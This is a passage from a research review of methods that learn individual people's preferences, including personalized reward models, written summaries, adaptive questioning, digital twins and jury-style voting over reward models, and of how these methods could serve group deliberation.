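Shenfeld and colleagues also recruited 28 volunteers, who each compared 30 pairs of chatbot replies. The system fitted each volunteer's weights to the first 15 choices. In the other 15 pairs, one reply came from GPT-4o and the other was a version of it adapted to the volunteer's weights. Volunteers preferred the adapted reply 67% of the time, with a margin of error of about ten points. The features came entirely from simulated users, so features learned from one population can be useful for another, at least when the differences are stylistic.

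Learning the features requires several people to judge the same pair of texts. Otherwise it is hard to tell whether two people chose differently because they have different tastes or because they read different texts. In PRISM, everyone had their own conversations, so Shenfeld and colleagues added simulated judgements until there were 50 for each prompt. The organisers of a deliberation could easily do this by giving members some of the same statements to compare.

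VPL, which uses a second network to turn a person's earlier choices into a vector, was also retested against this method. With five answers from each simulated newcomer, VPL did about as well as the weighted features. With 20 answers, replies adapted by weighted features beat unadapted ones 85% of the time, compared with 80% for replies adapted by VPL. VPL had stopped improving after ten answers.

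### More people or more answers from each?

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, proved a result about how to spend a limited budget for training data. Suppose that *m* people each make *n* comparisons. The result limits the gap between a model's average error on those comparisons and its average error across the whole population:

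$$\text{gap} \le \frac{1}{3m}\left[g + \sqrt{g^2 + 18gm\left(\frac{V_w}{n} + V_b\right)}\,\right]$$

Here $V_w$ measures how much the error varies from one comparison to the next for the same person, and $V_b$ measures how much the average error varies between people. The number *g* is ln(2/δ), where δ is the chance that the limit fails.

More answers from the same people shrink only the $V_w$ part. $V_b$ remains even with unlimited answers from each person, because the people in the sample may not be typical. More people shrink the whole expression. In an invented example, an organiser can collect at most 10,000 comparisons, the error runs from 0 to 1, both variances are 0.05, and the limit has to hold with 95% probability.

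| People | Comparisons from each | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.075 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.021 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.009 |

Even if the 100 people answered an unlimited number of questions, the limit would fall only from 0.075 to 0.074. For a fixed total number of comparisons, the formula always gives the lowest limit when as many people as possible make one comparison each.

An organiser shouldn't take that literally. A small gap means that the model will do about as well on strangers as on its training data, and it could do badly on both. One comparison gives almost no information about a person's weights, so it would be hard to learn which tastes go together. Barreto and colleagues present the result as a guide to the trade-off and acknowledge that recruiting so many people may not be feasible. The result also covers only the data for training the shared features, so a newcomer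 still has to answer enough questions to fit their own weights.

In their experiments, about 30 comparisons were enough. They defined 13 features of a text, such as its length or its number of adverbs, and created simulated people who liked or disliked each one. The model never received these features and had to learn its own. It predicted the choices of 500 new simulated people, and did better when more people contributed training data, as the theory suggests.

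With only ten comparisons from each newcomer, the model predicted their preferences correctly about 70% of the time. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the same ten comparisons in a prompt, did no better than chance. Prompting might still work for political opinions, because chatbot models have learned from vast amounts of text which political views tend to go together. They have no similar knowledge to draw on for someone who likes adverbs and dislikes long replies.

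Barreto and colleagues also tested whether an existing pooled reward model can be adapted to new people. They trained one without data on who made each choice, then refitted only its last layer to each new person. The refitted model did no better than the original. Fitting personal weights therefore helps only if the model's features capture what people disagree about, and learning those features requires training that keeps track of who made each choice.

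### Views that the features leave out

Suppose a fourth committee member, Nora, cares mainly about keeping the building safe. She wants to repair the roof first, then buy books, then open on Sundays. The model has no feature for safety. Books and the roof are equally convenient, and books do more for children. LoRe doesn't allow negative weights, so it always scores Books at least as high as Roof and can't predict Nora's ranking, however many questions she answers.

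The other two versions allow negative weights. If Nora's weights are −2 for convenience and −1 for children, her predicted scores are −3 for Roof, −5 for Books and −6 for Sunday, which is her correct order. But these weights also imply that she dislikes convenience and children's services. If a language model then proposes closing the library in the evenings, with a convenience score of −3 and no effect on children, her predicted score is 6, so the system would predict that she prefers this to repairing the roof.

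Predictions can therefore match all of a person's known answers and still be badly wrong about a new statement. Retraining the features with data from more people like Nora would help, but training reduces the total error, so a concern that matters to one person in a hundred has little influence on which features are learned. Adding features lets the model capture rarer concerns but requires more answers from each newcomer. As Barreto and colleagues point out, a model with too many features may effectively become a set of separate models, one for each person in the training data.

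People can look at their own weights, but the weights mean little without names for the features. Shenfeld and colleagues gave GPT-4 the texts that scored highest and lowest on each feature and asked it for a label. It suggested labels such as "Informal vs. Formal", which resembled the tastes the researchers had given their simulated users. These labels are guesses. Many different sets of features and weights give exactly the same predictions, so a feature may not match any idea a person would recognise. An organiser could add some named features by hand, as Barreto and colleagues suggest for qualities such as safety and factuality. Nora could then at least notice that her weight for building safety was too low.

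### A written summary

A written summary of a person's preferences can describe a concern that no feature measures. *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2026) presents PLUS, a method that stores a short summary for each person. A language model writes the summary from a few of that person's earlier choices or conversations, and a shared reward model uses it to score new texts.

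The Habermas Machine also gives a shared model a text about the person, but there the participants write it. PLUS has to learn what a useful summary contains, so it trains the summarizer and the reward model together, in alternating steps:

1. The summarizer writes a summary of a person from their earlier choices.
2. The reward model uses the summary to predict which of two other texts the person chose.
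3. The summarizer receives a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the actual choice. Reinforcement learning makes summaries that earn higher rewards more likely.
4. The reward model then trains on the same summaries, using the Bradley-Terry penalty.

A summary is good by this standard if it helps predict the person's next choice. In one dataset, half of the simulated users preferred to talk about cats and half about dogs. An untrained summarizer sometimes wrote that a user liked "short, factual information", which was true of the replies they had chosen but useless for predicting the next choice. After training, it wrote that the user was interested in cats.

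Nam and colleagues compared PLUS with a pooled reward model, a model that read the earlier choices directly, and a version of PLUS with an untrained summarizer. The table gives the percentage of choices each model predicted correctly. The UltraFeedback users are simulated, and each values certain qualities in a reply, such as honesty or helpfulness.

| Dataset | Pooled | Earlier choices | Untrained summarizer | PLUS |
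|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 44 | 100 | 96 | 100 |
| UltraFeedback, two qualities | 58 | 60 | 60 | 69 |
| UltraFeedback, four qualities | 54 | 57 | 57 | 62 |
| PRISM, people in the training data | 60 | 60 | 61 | 63 |
| PRISM, new people | 63 | 61 | 62 | 60 |

With two qualities, PLUS did as well as a model given exactly what each user valued. Training the summarizer and the reward model together was essential. Accuracy was 59% when GPT-4o wrote the summaries and only the reward model was trained, even though GPT-4o was a far more capable writer than the small summarizer. PLUS also worked well on new subjects. After training on cats and dogs, it correctly predicted 94% of choices by users who preferred rabbits or birds, compared with 73% for the model given earlier choices directly.

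The gains almost disappeared with real people. For people in the PRISM training data, PLUS beat the pooled model by three points on new conversations. For 308 people who were not in that data, PLUS did three points worse than the pooled model. Nam and colleagues give no margin of error, so the ranking of the methods could be partly due to chance, but there is no sign that the summaries helped. Nam and colleagues suggest that the pooled model did well by predicting what most people like, and that 1,000 training users were too few for such varied preferences.

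This result is hard to reconcile with LoRe's ten-point lead for newcomers on the same dataset. The two teams used different reward models and split the data differently, and neither tested the other's method. A group of strangers consists entirely of newcomers, so an organiser shouldn't rely on either result without testing it on their own participants.

The summaries helped GPT-4o more than GPT-4.1. They raised GPT-4o's accuracy on new people's choices from 66% to 72%. GPT-4.1, a newer model, was already right 74% of the time using only its general knowledge of which replies people like, and the small summarizer's output made no difference. On controversial topics, which are closer to what groups deliberate about, summaries of people in the training data raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 52% to 73% and GPT-4.1's from 69% to 72%.

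People can read these summaries, and Nam and colleagues propose, but haven't tested, letting people edit their own. An edit would change the reward model's input immediately, without retraining. It is less certain to improve the predictions, because the reward model may have learned little about what follows from an unusual view. If Nora added that she cares about building safety, the model would still have to infer that she would want the roof repaired. The summarizer might also leave out a rare concern, since mentioning it would seldom have earned a reward in training.

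A group would also have to change what the summaries cover. For PRISM, the summarizer was instructed to ignore the topics of particular conversations and focus on preferences that carry over to new ones. One summary describes a person who likes detailed, balanced answers. That helps set a chatbot's tone, but to predict the person's response to a proposal to restrict abortion, the group would need to know their position on abortion.

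### From personal weights to a vote

These experiments all personalized chatbot replies or summaries, and none chose a statement or policy for a group. The Habermas Machine and generative social choice made group choices using the participants' own words, and the food donation project used hand-picked features.

Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, combines learned weights with voting. Rachel Freedman, the first author of the kidney-exchange study, wants AI systems to keep up as a society's values change, without a complete retraining each time. The proposed pipeline has three stages:

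1. Learn shared features and each person's weights from their comparisons, as in LoRe.
2. Have a language model write several candidate responses to a question. A "jury" of personal reward models then ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner.
3. When values may have changed, ask new people a small selection of the original questions. Fit their weights to the same features and add them to the pool of possible jurors.

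Only the order of each juror's scores counts, so doubling all of Ana's weights wouldn't give her more influence. Freedman mainly uses instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the response with the fewest first-place votes and transfers them to each juror's next choice. Like the Schulze method, it isn't affected by near copies of a response.

The demonstration uses simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. Freedman uses six features from moral psychology instead of learning them: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Each simulated person has a weight for each feature, drawn from a distribution that Freedman set by hand. For example, a typical 16th-century traditionalist has 1.2 for authority and −1.0 for equality, while a typical 21st-century progressive has −0.4 for authority and 1.2 for equality. Claude Opus 5 wrote the responses, which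 were rated blind on each of the six features.

The system estimated each person's weights from their comparisons and used them to rank responses to new questions. The estimated weights put between 86% and 91% of pairs in the same order as the true weights, depending on the century. This tests only the fitting step, because the simulated people's preferences follow the same formula as the model and depend only on the six features.

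Freedman then had juries of 30 vote on ten responses to each of three questions, and drew each type of jury 200 times. The mixed juries had ten members from each century. The table lists, by number, the response that won most often.

| | Gender equality | Marriage | Witchcraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16th century | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 20th century | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| 21st century | 3 | 9 or 1 | 9 or 4 |
| Mixed, plurality or instant runoff | 6 | 4 | 3 |
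| Mixed, Borda or Copeland | 8 | 6 | 3 |

On gender equality and marriage, the mixed jury's 16th-century favourite won under plurality, which counts only first places, and under instant runoff. The 20th-century favourite won under Borda count and Copeland's method, which both use the whole ranking. Copeland's method picks the response that wins the most head-to-head contests. The 16th-century jurors agreed with each other much more than the others did, so they probably ranked the same response first while the other jurors split their first places.

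Freedman suggests that the voting rule may matter more when jurors are more diverse. The four rules agreed in seven of the nine cases where all jurors came from one century, but in only one of the three cases with a mixed jury. But the 20th-century jurors' rankings had almost as little in common as those of the mixed juries, yet all four rules agreed on all three questions. Three questions are too few to show whether diversity has this effect.

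The choice of jurors mattered too. On marriage, across 200 random draws of a 30-person mixed jury, the most frequent winner under instant runoff won only 41% of the time. Including everybody's reward model, where feasible, would remove this source of chance variation, and scoring a few dozen statements with six weights per person takes very little computation.

Freedman also proves a limit on how far a jury can differ from the current population. The limit is the sum of three parts: errors in the estimated weights, chance in who was recruited, and the age of the jurors' answers. If the population's weights shift by at most δ between rounds of recruitment, and the jury includes everyone from the last ω rounds, the third part is at most (ω − 1)δ/2. With five rounds and a shift of at most 0.1 between rounds, that part is at most 0.2. Keeping more rounds makes the jury larger, which reduces the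 effect of chance, but it also makes the jury's answers older.

The limit applies only to values that the fixed features can express. If people began to care about something the features don't measure, new jurors would get the closest available weights, and the jury would still count as up to date. To represent the new concern, the organiser would have to retrain the features, the resource-intensive step that the pipeline is meant to avoid.

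## What must each person tell the system, and how much?

A preference model learns which opinions and preferences tend to go together from other people's judgements, which an organiser can collect months in advance from strangers with no stake in the decision. The model also needs information about each participant, which has to come from that participant, usually in the hour or less they are willing to give.

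Existing systems divide this work very differently. The table includes IRDA, a dialogue system that Blair, Larson and Law (2025) describe in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*.

| System | What each participant supplies | What other people supply |
|---|---|---|
| Polis | Votes on short statements | Votes in the same conversation |
| Community Notes | At least ten ratings of notes | Ratings of the same notes |
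| Remesh | A written answer, votes, and choices between pairs of answers | Votes and choices in the same session |
| Moral Machine models | About 14 choices | Nothing |
| Habermas Machine | An opinion paragraph, later a critique | Rankings by 2,473 people, in advance |
| Generative social choice | Five written answers and five ratings with reasons | Nothing beyond the chatbot's general training |
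| LoRe | From about 4 to 50 choices between texts | Choices by many people, in advance |
| IRDA | A dialogue of 16 to 18 minutes | Nothing beyond the chatbot's general training |
| Habermolt | An interview, which later decisions can reuse | Nothing beyond the chatbot's general training |

A large organisation can afford to collect other people's judgements. Bakker and colleagues spent about £46,000 on 3,211 participants, or roughly £14 each, which covered both their training data and their tests. The judgements may not have to concern the group's own topic. Bakker and colleagues kept 14 topics out of the training data, and on these topics groups preferred the system's statements to those of simpler versions about as strongly as on topics that were in the training data. People were judging finished statements, so this is only indirect evidence that the reward model worked on unfamiliar topics.

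Participants' time is harder to obtain. Bakker and colleagues allowed about one minute for rating each statement, so writing an opinion paragraph takes a participant about as long as rating five statements.

### What each kind of answer reveals

A written opinion gives a person's reasons as well as their position, and the reasons help the system predict their response to statements that haven't been written yet. A vote against Sunday opening shows only that Chloe opposes it. But if she writes that it would take staff away from the children's sessions, the system can predict that she might accept Sunday opening with extra staff.

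A few ratings show how someone uses the rating scale, which an opinion can't. This matters mainly when the aggregation rule compares one person's numbers with another's.

Votes are quicker to collect but leave gaps that depend on how the question is asked. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) compares agreement votes with choices between pairs. Agreement votes show whether a person supports a statement, but if Ana agrees with both books and the roof, they don't show which she prefers. Choices between pairs can produce a full ranking, but someone who likes every proposal and someone who hates every proposal could make the same choices. A group that wants to protect its least satisfied member therefore needs agreement votes or ratings, while the Schulze method can work from choices between pairs. Remesh collects equal numbers of agreement votes and pair choices.

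A critique can show what an opinion left out, because a draft may raise a point the person hadn't thought to mention. But critiques arrive late, after the system has used its predictions to choose the draft.

These accounts of what each kind of answer contributes are plausible, but few experiments have removed one kind and measured how much worse the predictions became. Neither the ablations of the Habermas Machine nor Bakker and colleagues' test with excluded opinions did so.

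### Does it help to talk the answers over?

Blair, Larson and Law did run a test of this kind. IRDA learns what a person means by a value such as "respectful" in the following steps:

1. The system sorts examples of behaviour into clusters and shows the participant one typical example from each. The participant judges each example and explains why.
2. A language model suggests which features the participant seems to be using, and lists others they might have overlooked. The participant responds to both lists.
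3. If this changes the participant's mind, they return to the examples and revise their answers.
4. The system finds the new example it is least sure about and asks the participant to judge and explain that one too.
5. The whole conversation goes into a prompt, and the language model uses it to judge further examples.

Blair, Larson and Law call the result an individualized reward model. It is another case of conditioning, since the weights of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chatbot model, are the same for every person.

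In one study, 21 people at the University of Waterloo judged whether a computer character was respectful while it gathered apples near its neighbours' orchards. In another, nine people decided what a driverless car should do in a dilemma. To measure the value of reflection, the researchers compared IRDA with a version that used explained examples without discussing features. They also trained small neural networks on up to 30 of each participant's unexplained judgements. The table gives the percentage accuracy on new examples. For the apple study, this averages the accuracy on respectful and disrespectful behaviour, so guessing would score 50.

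| Method | Respectful behaviour | Driverless cars |
|---|---|---|
| IRDA | 68 | 65 |
| Explained examples without reflection | 59 | 53 |
| Separate network for each person | 59 | 79 |
| One pooled network | 48 | 77 |

When the reflection was removed, performance dropped by 9 points in the apple study and 12 in the driving study. The driving study had only nine participants, so the true loss there could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 27 points. Only seven of the 21 people in the apple study and one of the nine in the driving study went through the loop for revising their answers, so the benefit seems to come mostly from people explaining themselves better rather than changing their definitions.

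One result from the driving study also counts against long dialogues. The separate networks beat IRDA by 14 points, although they received no explanations. At the participants' pace, 30 plain judgements took about seven minutes, while the average dialogue took 18. But the networks had the advantage of receiving each dilemma as a list of 26 relevant numbers. When they received pictures instead, the separate networks fell to 67%, while a pooled one reached 77%.

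In the apple study, by contrast, participants used 12 different features to decide what was respectful. One person cared only whether the character stayed in its own part of the field, while three others used seven features each. Only one pair of participants used the same set. Pooling their judgements did not help, and the dialogue worked best. Proposals for a library are closer to this case, because nobody can list in advance everything that members might care about. But the study had few participants, mostly young and all from one university, and it used GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models.

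### Choosing the next question

No group can vote on every statement in an unlimited list. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* describes a hypothetical case in which everyone on Earth contributes one statement and then votes continuously for a year, at ten seconds per vote. They would cast 0.04% of the possible votes. Since a system can ask so few of the possible questions, it should ask those whose answers are most informative.

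Researchers measure this with *expected information gain*, the amount by which an answer should reduce the system's uncertainty about a person. They measure uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If *t* is what the system wants to learn and *y* is the answer to a question, the gain is

$$\text{gain} = H(y) - H(y \mid t)$$

*H(y)* is the uncertainty about the answer, and *H(y | t)* is the uncertainty that would remain if the system already had *t*. In an invented example, a library member is equally likely to be a parent or a commuter, and the system has to determine which.

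| Question | Parents who agree | Commuters who agree | Uncertainty about the answer | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a weekday story hour? | 90% | 10% | 1.00 bit | 0.53 bits |
| Paint the reading room green? | 50% | 50% | 1.00 bit | 0 |
| Keep the library open? | 95% | 95% | 0.29 bits | 0 |

The answers about the story hour and the paint are equally hard to predict, but only the answer about the story hour helps to separate parents from commuters. IRDA asks about the example it predicts with the least confidence, so it ranks these two questions equally and may waste some of its questions on pure whims.

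Real groups don't have a ready-made list of the types of people in them. Wang and Zollo (2025), in *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language*, do without one by training a language model to simulate a person's future answers. Before asking a question, the system simulates possible replies and estimates how much each would narrow its later predictions. In tests that included opinion polls, this method identified useful questions better than the methods they compared it with.

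Information about a person is useful only if it bears on the decision. Whether a member is a parent may matter a great deal for planning story hours but not for choosing a roofer. *VISTA* (2026) describes a system that chooses the survey question expected to reveal most about a person's answers to a particular set of target questions. The system draws 64 possible descriptions of the person that fit their answers so far, and uses models fitted to earlier respondents to estimate how someone matching each description would answer. It stops when the best remaining question is expected to reveal less than a set fraction of what the best first question was expected to reveal. People whose views are easy to infer can therefore finish sooner.

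Participants may also skip a question. *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (2026) therefore includes the chance of getting a response in the calculation. Suppose a demanding question would yield 0.53 bits but only 40% of people would answer it, while an easier one would yield 0.30 bits and 90% would answer. Multiplying each question's bits by its response rate gives 0.21 bits for the demanding question and 0.27 for the easier one, so the easier one is the better choice.

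*Whom to Query for What* (2026) describes a system that selects both which people to ask and what to ask them. It infers everyone else's views from their demographics and their similarity to those who answered. This suits an organiser who wants to know what the group thinks overall. It is riskier for predicting individuals, because the predictions for people who were never asked are based on others who resemble them.

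### How Remesh fills in the missing votes

Remesh, which the United Nations has used in Libya, Yemen and elsewhere, randomly chooses which answers each participant judges. A moderator sends a question to the group, each participant writes one answer, and the software then asks them to vote on other people's answers or compare pairs of them. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* explains that every possible vote or pair has the same chance of selection, so that all answers are treated equally. An hour-long session typically includes about 30 of these rounds, each lasting a few minutes. Rather than choosing at random, Polis favours statements whose votes will help it sort people into groups.

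Most participants never see most of the answers, so Remesh predicts the missing votes. *Elicitation Inference Optimization for Multi-Principal-Agent Alignment* (Konya, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) describes STUMP, the model that makes these predictions from the text of the answers and the hidden factors. What STUMP learns in one session can carry over to other groups, subjects and languages.

Konya and colleagues measure efficiency as the number of cells in the table divided by the number of answers collected. Suppose each person gives 20 answers. With 100 people and 100 statements, 2,000 answers cover 10,000 cells, or five cells per answer. With 1,000 people and 1,000 statements, 20,000 answers cover a million cells, or 50 per answer. Konya and colleagues found that the number of answers needed from each person stayed constant as the group and the list of statements grew, so efficiency grew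 in this way.

According to *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023), Remesh uses the predictions to estimate how each participant would rank all the answers, then selects a few so that everyone has at least one that they prefer to nearly all the others. The result resembles a slate from generative social choice, except that the participants wrote the answers themselves.

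Revel and Pénigaud report that Remesh predicts votes with 75 to 80% accuracy, but they give no baseline. If 70% of all votes were "agree", a model that always predicted "agree" would be 70% accurate without using any information about the voters. Remesh also predicts votes on answers that other participants have already judged, so its accuracy would probably be lower for newly written statements.

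### Interviewing people once and keeping notes

Each Habermolt agent uses the same notes about its user in every deliberation, so that people don't have to answer new questions for each decision. By May 2026 the site had 159 agents, 140 deliberations and 2,404 opinions.

Users set how often their agent looks for new deliberations. The agent reads the open ones and joins those where it judges its notes sufficient, and it may add a candidate statement of its own. When a user sends the agent to a particular deliberation, it first interviews them about the topic and updates its notes.

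General notes seem to be a poor substitute for asking about the topic. Low and colleagues found that opinions agents wrote from their notes alone were more alike than those written after an interview on the topic (0.745 against 0.649).

Agents with longer notes did not write more distinctive opinions. Across 772 opinions written from notes alone, the correlation between the length of an agent's notes and the similarity of its opinion to the others was +0.15 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), so opinions based on longer notes were, if anything, slightly less distinctive. Users with long notes may have more in common with each other. Another possible explanation is that relevance matters more than length, since pages about someone's views on housing may contain nothing about library hours.

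Similarity doesn't measure accuracy, though, and only 33 opinions followed a topic interview. A better test would be to have users rank some statements themselves and compare their rankings with their agents'.

Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a group statement. Two language models judged that the site's own method represented users best. However, the models' only information about each user was the agent's notes and opinion, so they couldn't detect anything the notes had left out.

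Users can correct such omissions but rarely do. Of 91 people whose agents had submitted opinions through the site, only eight had ever revised one. The site had exactly one ranking on record for each agent in each deliberation. To encourage corrections, it sends a weekly email about the action that a language model rates as most likely to misrepresent the user. An organiser still shouldn't assume that a prediction is right just because nobody objected to it.

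### People disagree with themselves

Even a perfect preference model would make errors, because people rate the same text differently on different occasions. Bakker and colleagues compared participants' two ratings of each statement and excluded 31% of the 1,687 people in their tests as too inconsistent, about the same share as in the training data. A group can't exclude a third of its members from a decision, so predictions for everyone would probably be less accurate than predictions for the people they kept.

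Suppose someone prefers Books to Roof but has a 10% chance of choosing Roof on any one reading. If two readings are independent, the two choices will match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. A model that always predicted the person's underlying preference would be right about either choice 90% of the time, so it would predict the second choice better than the person's first choice does.

If the chance of a slip is 20%, the two readings match only 68% of the time and no model can exceed 80% accuracy. Remesh's reported 75 to 80% would be close to that limit for people like this, but well below the limit for more consistent voters. An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without measuring how consistent the participants are.

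Two ratings of the same statement in one session probably overstate a person's consistency, since people may remember their first answer. Repeating statements also takes time that participants could spend on new ones. An organiser could compromise by repeating only a few.

### Views that change along the way

People sometimes seem inconsistent because they have changed their minds. In the apple study, several participants began with a simple idea of respect, such as staying within one's own boundaries, and broadened it after seeing examples that didn't fit. Some adopted features that the language model had suggested. The dialogue therefore shaped their preferences as well as recording them. That may be welcome when people have never thought about an issue, and Revel and Pénigaud point out that people often have no ready-made opinion to report. But if one language model suggests the same overlooked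 features to every member of a group, it could push them all in the same direction.

New facts can also reverse a preference. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* gives the example of someone who opposes a tax law because they wrongly believe it would raise their taxes. A model could correctly predict this person's vote from their opening opinion, but the prediction would become wrong once someone explained the law. Groups using the Habermas Machine moved closer together, so some members' opening opinions must have been out of date by the end. Members' critiques give the system newer information, but only on the points they choose to raise.

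Habermolt has the opposite problem, because users who are absent from a discussion can't be persuaded by it. They may still change their minds after reading the result, or for unrelated reasons. When a user edits an opinion, the site can't tell whether the agent was wrong or the user has changed their mind. Low and colleagues suggest asking the user. If the agent was wrong, its earlier contributions to similar deliberations may need correcting too, whereas a change of mind doesn't mean they were wrong when the agent made them. At present, updating the notes affects only future contributions, and users have to find and correct the old ones themselves.

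## How accurate are predictions of individuals, and who is predicted worst?

A preference model can predict a group's average rating exactly and still be wrong about most of the group's members. On the library committee, Ana rated Sunday opening 7, Ben 5 and Chloe 1. The table compares three invented sets of predictions with those ratings.

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Mean | Average error | Correlation |
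|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real ratings | 7 | 5 | 1 | 4.3 | | |
| Same prediction for everyone | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 2.2 | none |
| Right ratings, wrong people | 1 | 5 | 7 | 4.3 | 4.0 | −0.93 |
| Right order, too close together | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4.0 | 1.7 | 0.98 |

The first two sets have the correct mean, and the second also has the correct spread. Only the third shows that Ana is keen on Sunday opening and Chloe isn't, although its mean is slightly off.

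The correlation here is calculated across people for one statement. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) distinguishes it from the correlation within one person across many questions. The within-person correlation can be high simply because a model predicts which answers are popular. An accuracy figure also needs to be compared with a baseline, such as always guessing the most common answer or predicting from demographics alone.

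### The first tests

In 2023 the Polis team gave a language model a participant's earlier votes and asked whether that person would agree with another statement. The model had no special training, yet its probabilities were almost perfectly calibrated. When it gave a 90% chance of agreement, the participant agreed about 90% of the time. In most cases it was at least 90% confident. *Generative Social Choice* calls this test closely related to its own, in which GPT-4o ordered 86.7% of pairs correctly.

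However, a model can be calibrated without distinguishing between individuals. If 90% of participants agree with a statement, a model that gives everyone a 90% chance of agreeing is perfectly calibrated but can't identify who disagrees.

*Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) tested how well language models could predict policy choices made by 267 Brazilians during the 2022 presidential election. The participants compared pairs of policies from a list of 67, taken from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. The researchers fine-tuned six models on the choices of half the participants, then used them to predict the other half's choices from short demographic profiles that included political orientation. Llama 2 was right 77% of the time, and three of the others were right 69% to 70% of the time.

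The models usually beat a rule predicting that people always choose their own side's policies. They were also right 65% to 77% of the time when both policies came from the same candidate, a case where that rule can't predict anything. But they had trained on other people's choices among the same 67 policies, so they could have learned which were popular with each kind of voter. Two people with the same profile got the same predictions.

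Predictions that can't distinguish between two people with the same profile can still improve a poll of the whole group. The choices of a random 5% of participants, about 13 people, explained roughly 30% of the variation in how often the full group chose each policy. Adding a model's predictions for some of the other participants raised this to about 75%.

### Interviews with a thousand people

Later studies gave the models much more information about each person. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, recruited 1,052 US adults for two-hour voice interviews with an AI about their life stories and their views on social issues. Participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes, twice, two weeks apart. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5 to predict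 each person's answers to 150 of the survey's questions. When the researchers gave the model survey answers as input, they left out the questions it had to predict.

| Basis of the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| A short paragraph by the participant about themselves | 59.7% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
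| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Participant's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The first version of the study attracted attention for predictions that were 85% as accurate as people's own repeated answers. The same calculation now gives 92% for predictions that combine interviews and surveys, but 75% for simply guessing the most common answer to each question, which ignores the individual. Combining interviews and surveys therefore closes about two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency. This is a substantial gain, and the best evidence so far that a general-purpose model can predict particular people's attitudes.

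The self-written paragraph didn't help. It described the person's background and personality, whereas the paragraph in the Habermas Machine is about the question the group is deciding, so the result doesn't directly apply there. It does suggest that a paragraph helps only if it covers the right subject.

### Digital twins on unfamiliar questions

In this research, a *digital twin* is a language model that answers as a particular person would, using information about that person. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) studied people who had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and economic preferences. Of these people, 1,784 returned to take part across 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. GPT-4.1 was given each person's earlier answers and responded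 to the same new questions.

Peng and colleagues define accuracy as 1 minus the ratio of the average error to the scale's range. If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.83. Even random answers score well on this measure.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
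| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The hundreds of extra answers improved the correlation but barely changed the accuracy. Peng and colleagues illustrate how this can happen with two people who have similar demographics but whose real answers are 2 and 4. A demographics-only model predicts 3 for both. A twin model might predict 3 and 5, which puts them in the right order but is still off by one point for each person.

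A correlation of 0.2 is weak, and the correlations were even lower for political questions. Newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, weren't much better, and the best configuration overall reached only 0.23.

The difference from Park and colleagues' result probably comes mostly from the questions each study asked. Park and colleagues' interviews and surveys covered the same broad subjects as the answers they predicted, and the interviews directly answered about one question in ten. Peng and colleagues asked about new situations that the earlier answers had little bearing on. Park and colleagues' predictions also failed when they went beyond attitudes. In five economic games with real money, no amount of information made the predictions better than guessing the average choice for everyone. For a group decision, then, a few answers about the issue may improve predictions more than hours of general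 questions. This fits Low and colleagues' finding that agents wrote more varied opinions after an interview on the topic.

### Predicting reactions to a group text

The dataset from *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) is closer to the task of choosing a statement as a group. In it, 4,500 US residents each wrote an opinion on one of ten questions about topics such as tariffs or tipping. They then read a machine-written summary of other people's opinions and rated it from 1 to 5 on four qualities, including how well it represented their own view and how suitable it was as a basis for policy.

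General-purpose models predicted these ratings from the person's opinion and the summary, but their correlations with the real ratings did not exceed 0.4 on any quality. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on data from 3,600 of the participants, reached an overall correlation of about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model. As with the Habermas Machine, training on relevant judgements mattered more than model size.

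Even the small model's correlation of 0.48 may overstate how well it predicts individuals. The model was tested on the same ten questions it was trained on, and the correlation pools different people, summaries and topics. A model could therefore score partly by recognising good summaries, without predicting how two people would differ over the same one.

### Which groups have measurably worse predictions?

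In their 2026 essay, Tessler and colleagues argue that fairness requires a preference model to be equally accurate for everyone. They worry about people who struggle to articulate their views or who communicate most naturally in non-standard English or another language. The Habermas Machine worked as well with a representative UK sample as with its usual participants. They still call for targeted tests of particular groups, because a system can work well overall but poorly for a minority. The Habermas Machine's training data, for example, included too few people over 65.

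Park and colleagues measured the gap in accuracy between the best- and worst-predicted groups in their simulations. The table gives this gap in percentage points.

| Groups compared by | Demographics only | Interview and survey answers | Participants' own consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political ideology | 7.9 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Education | 6.9 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Income | 3.7 | 2.6 | 3.9 |

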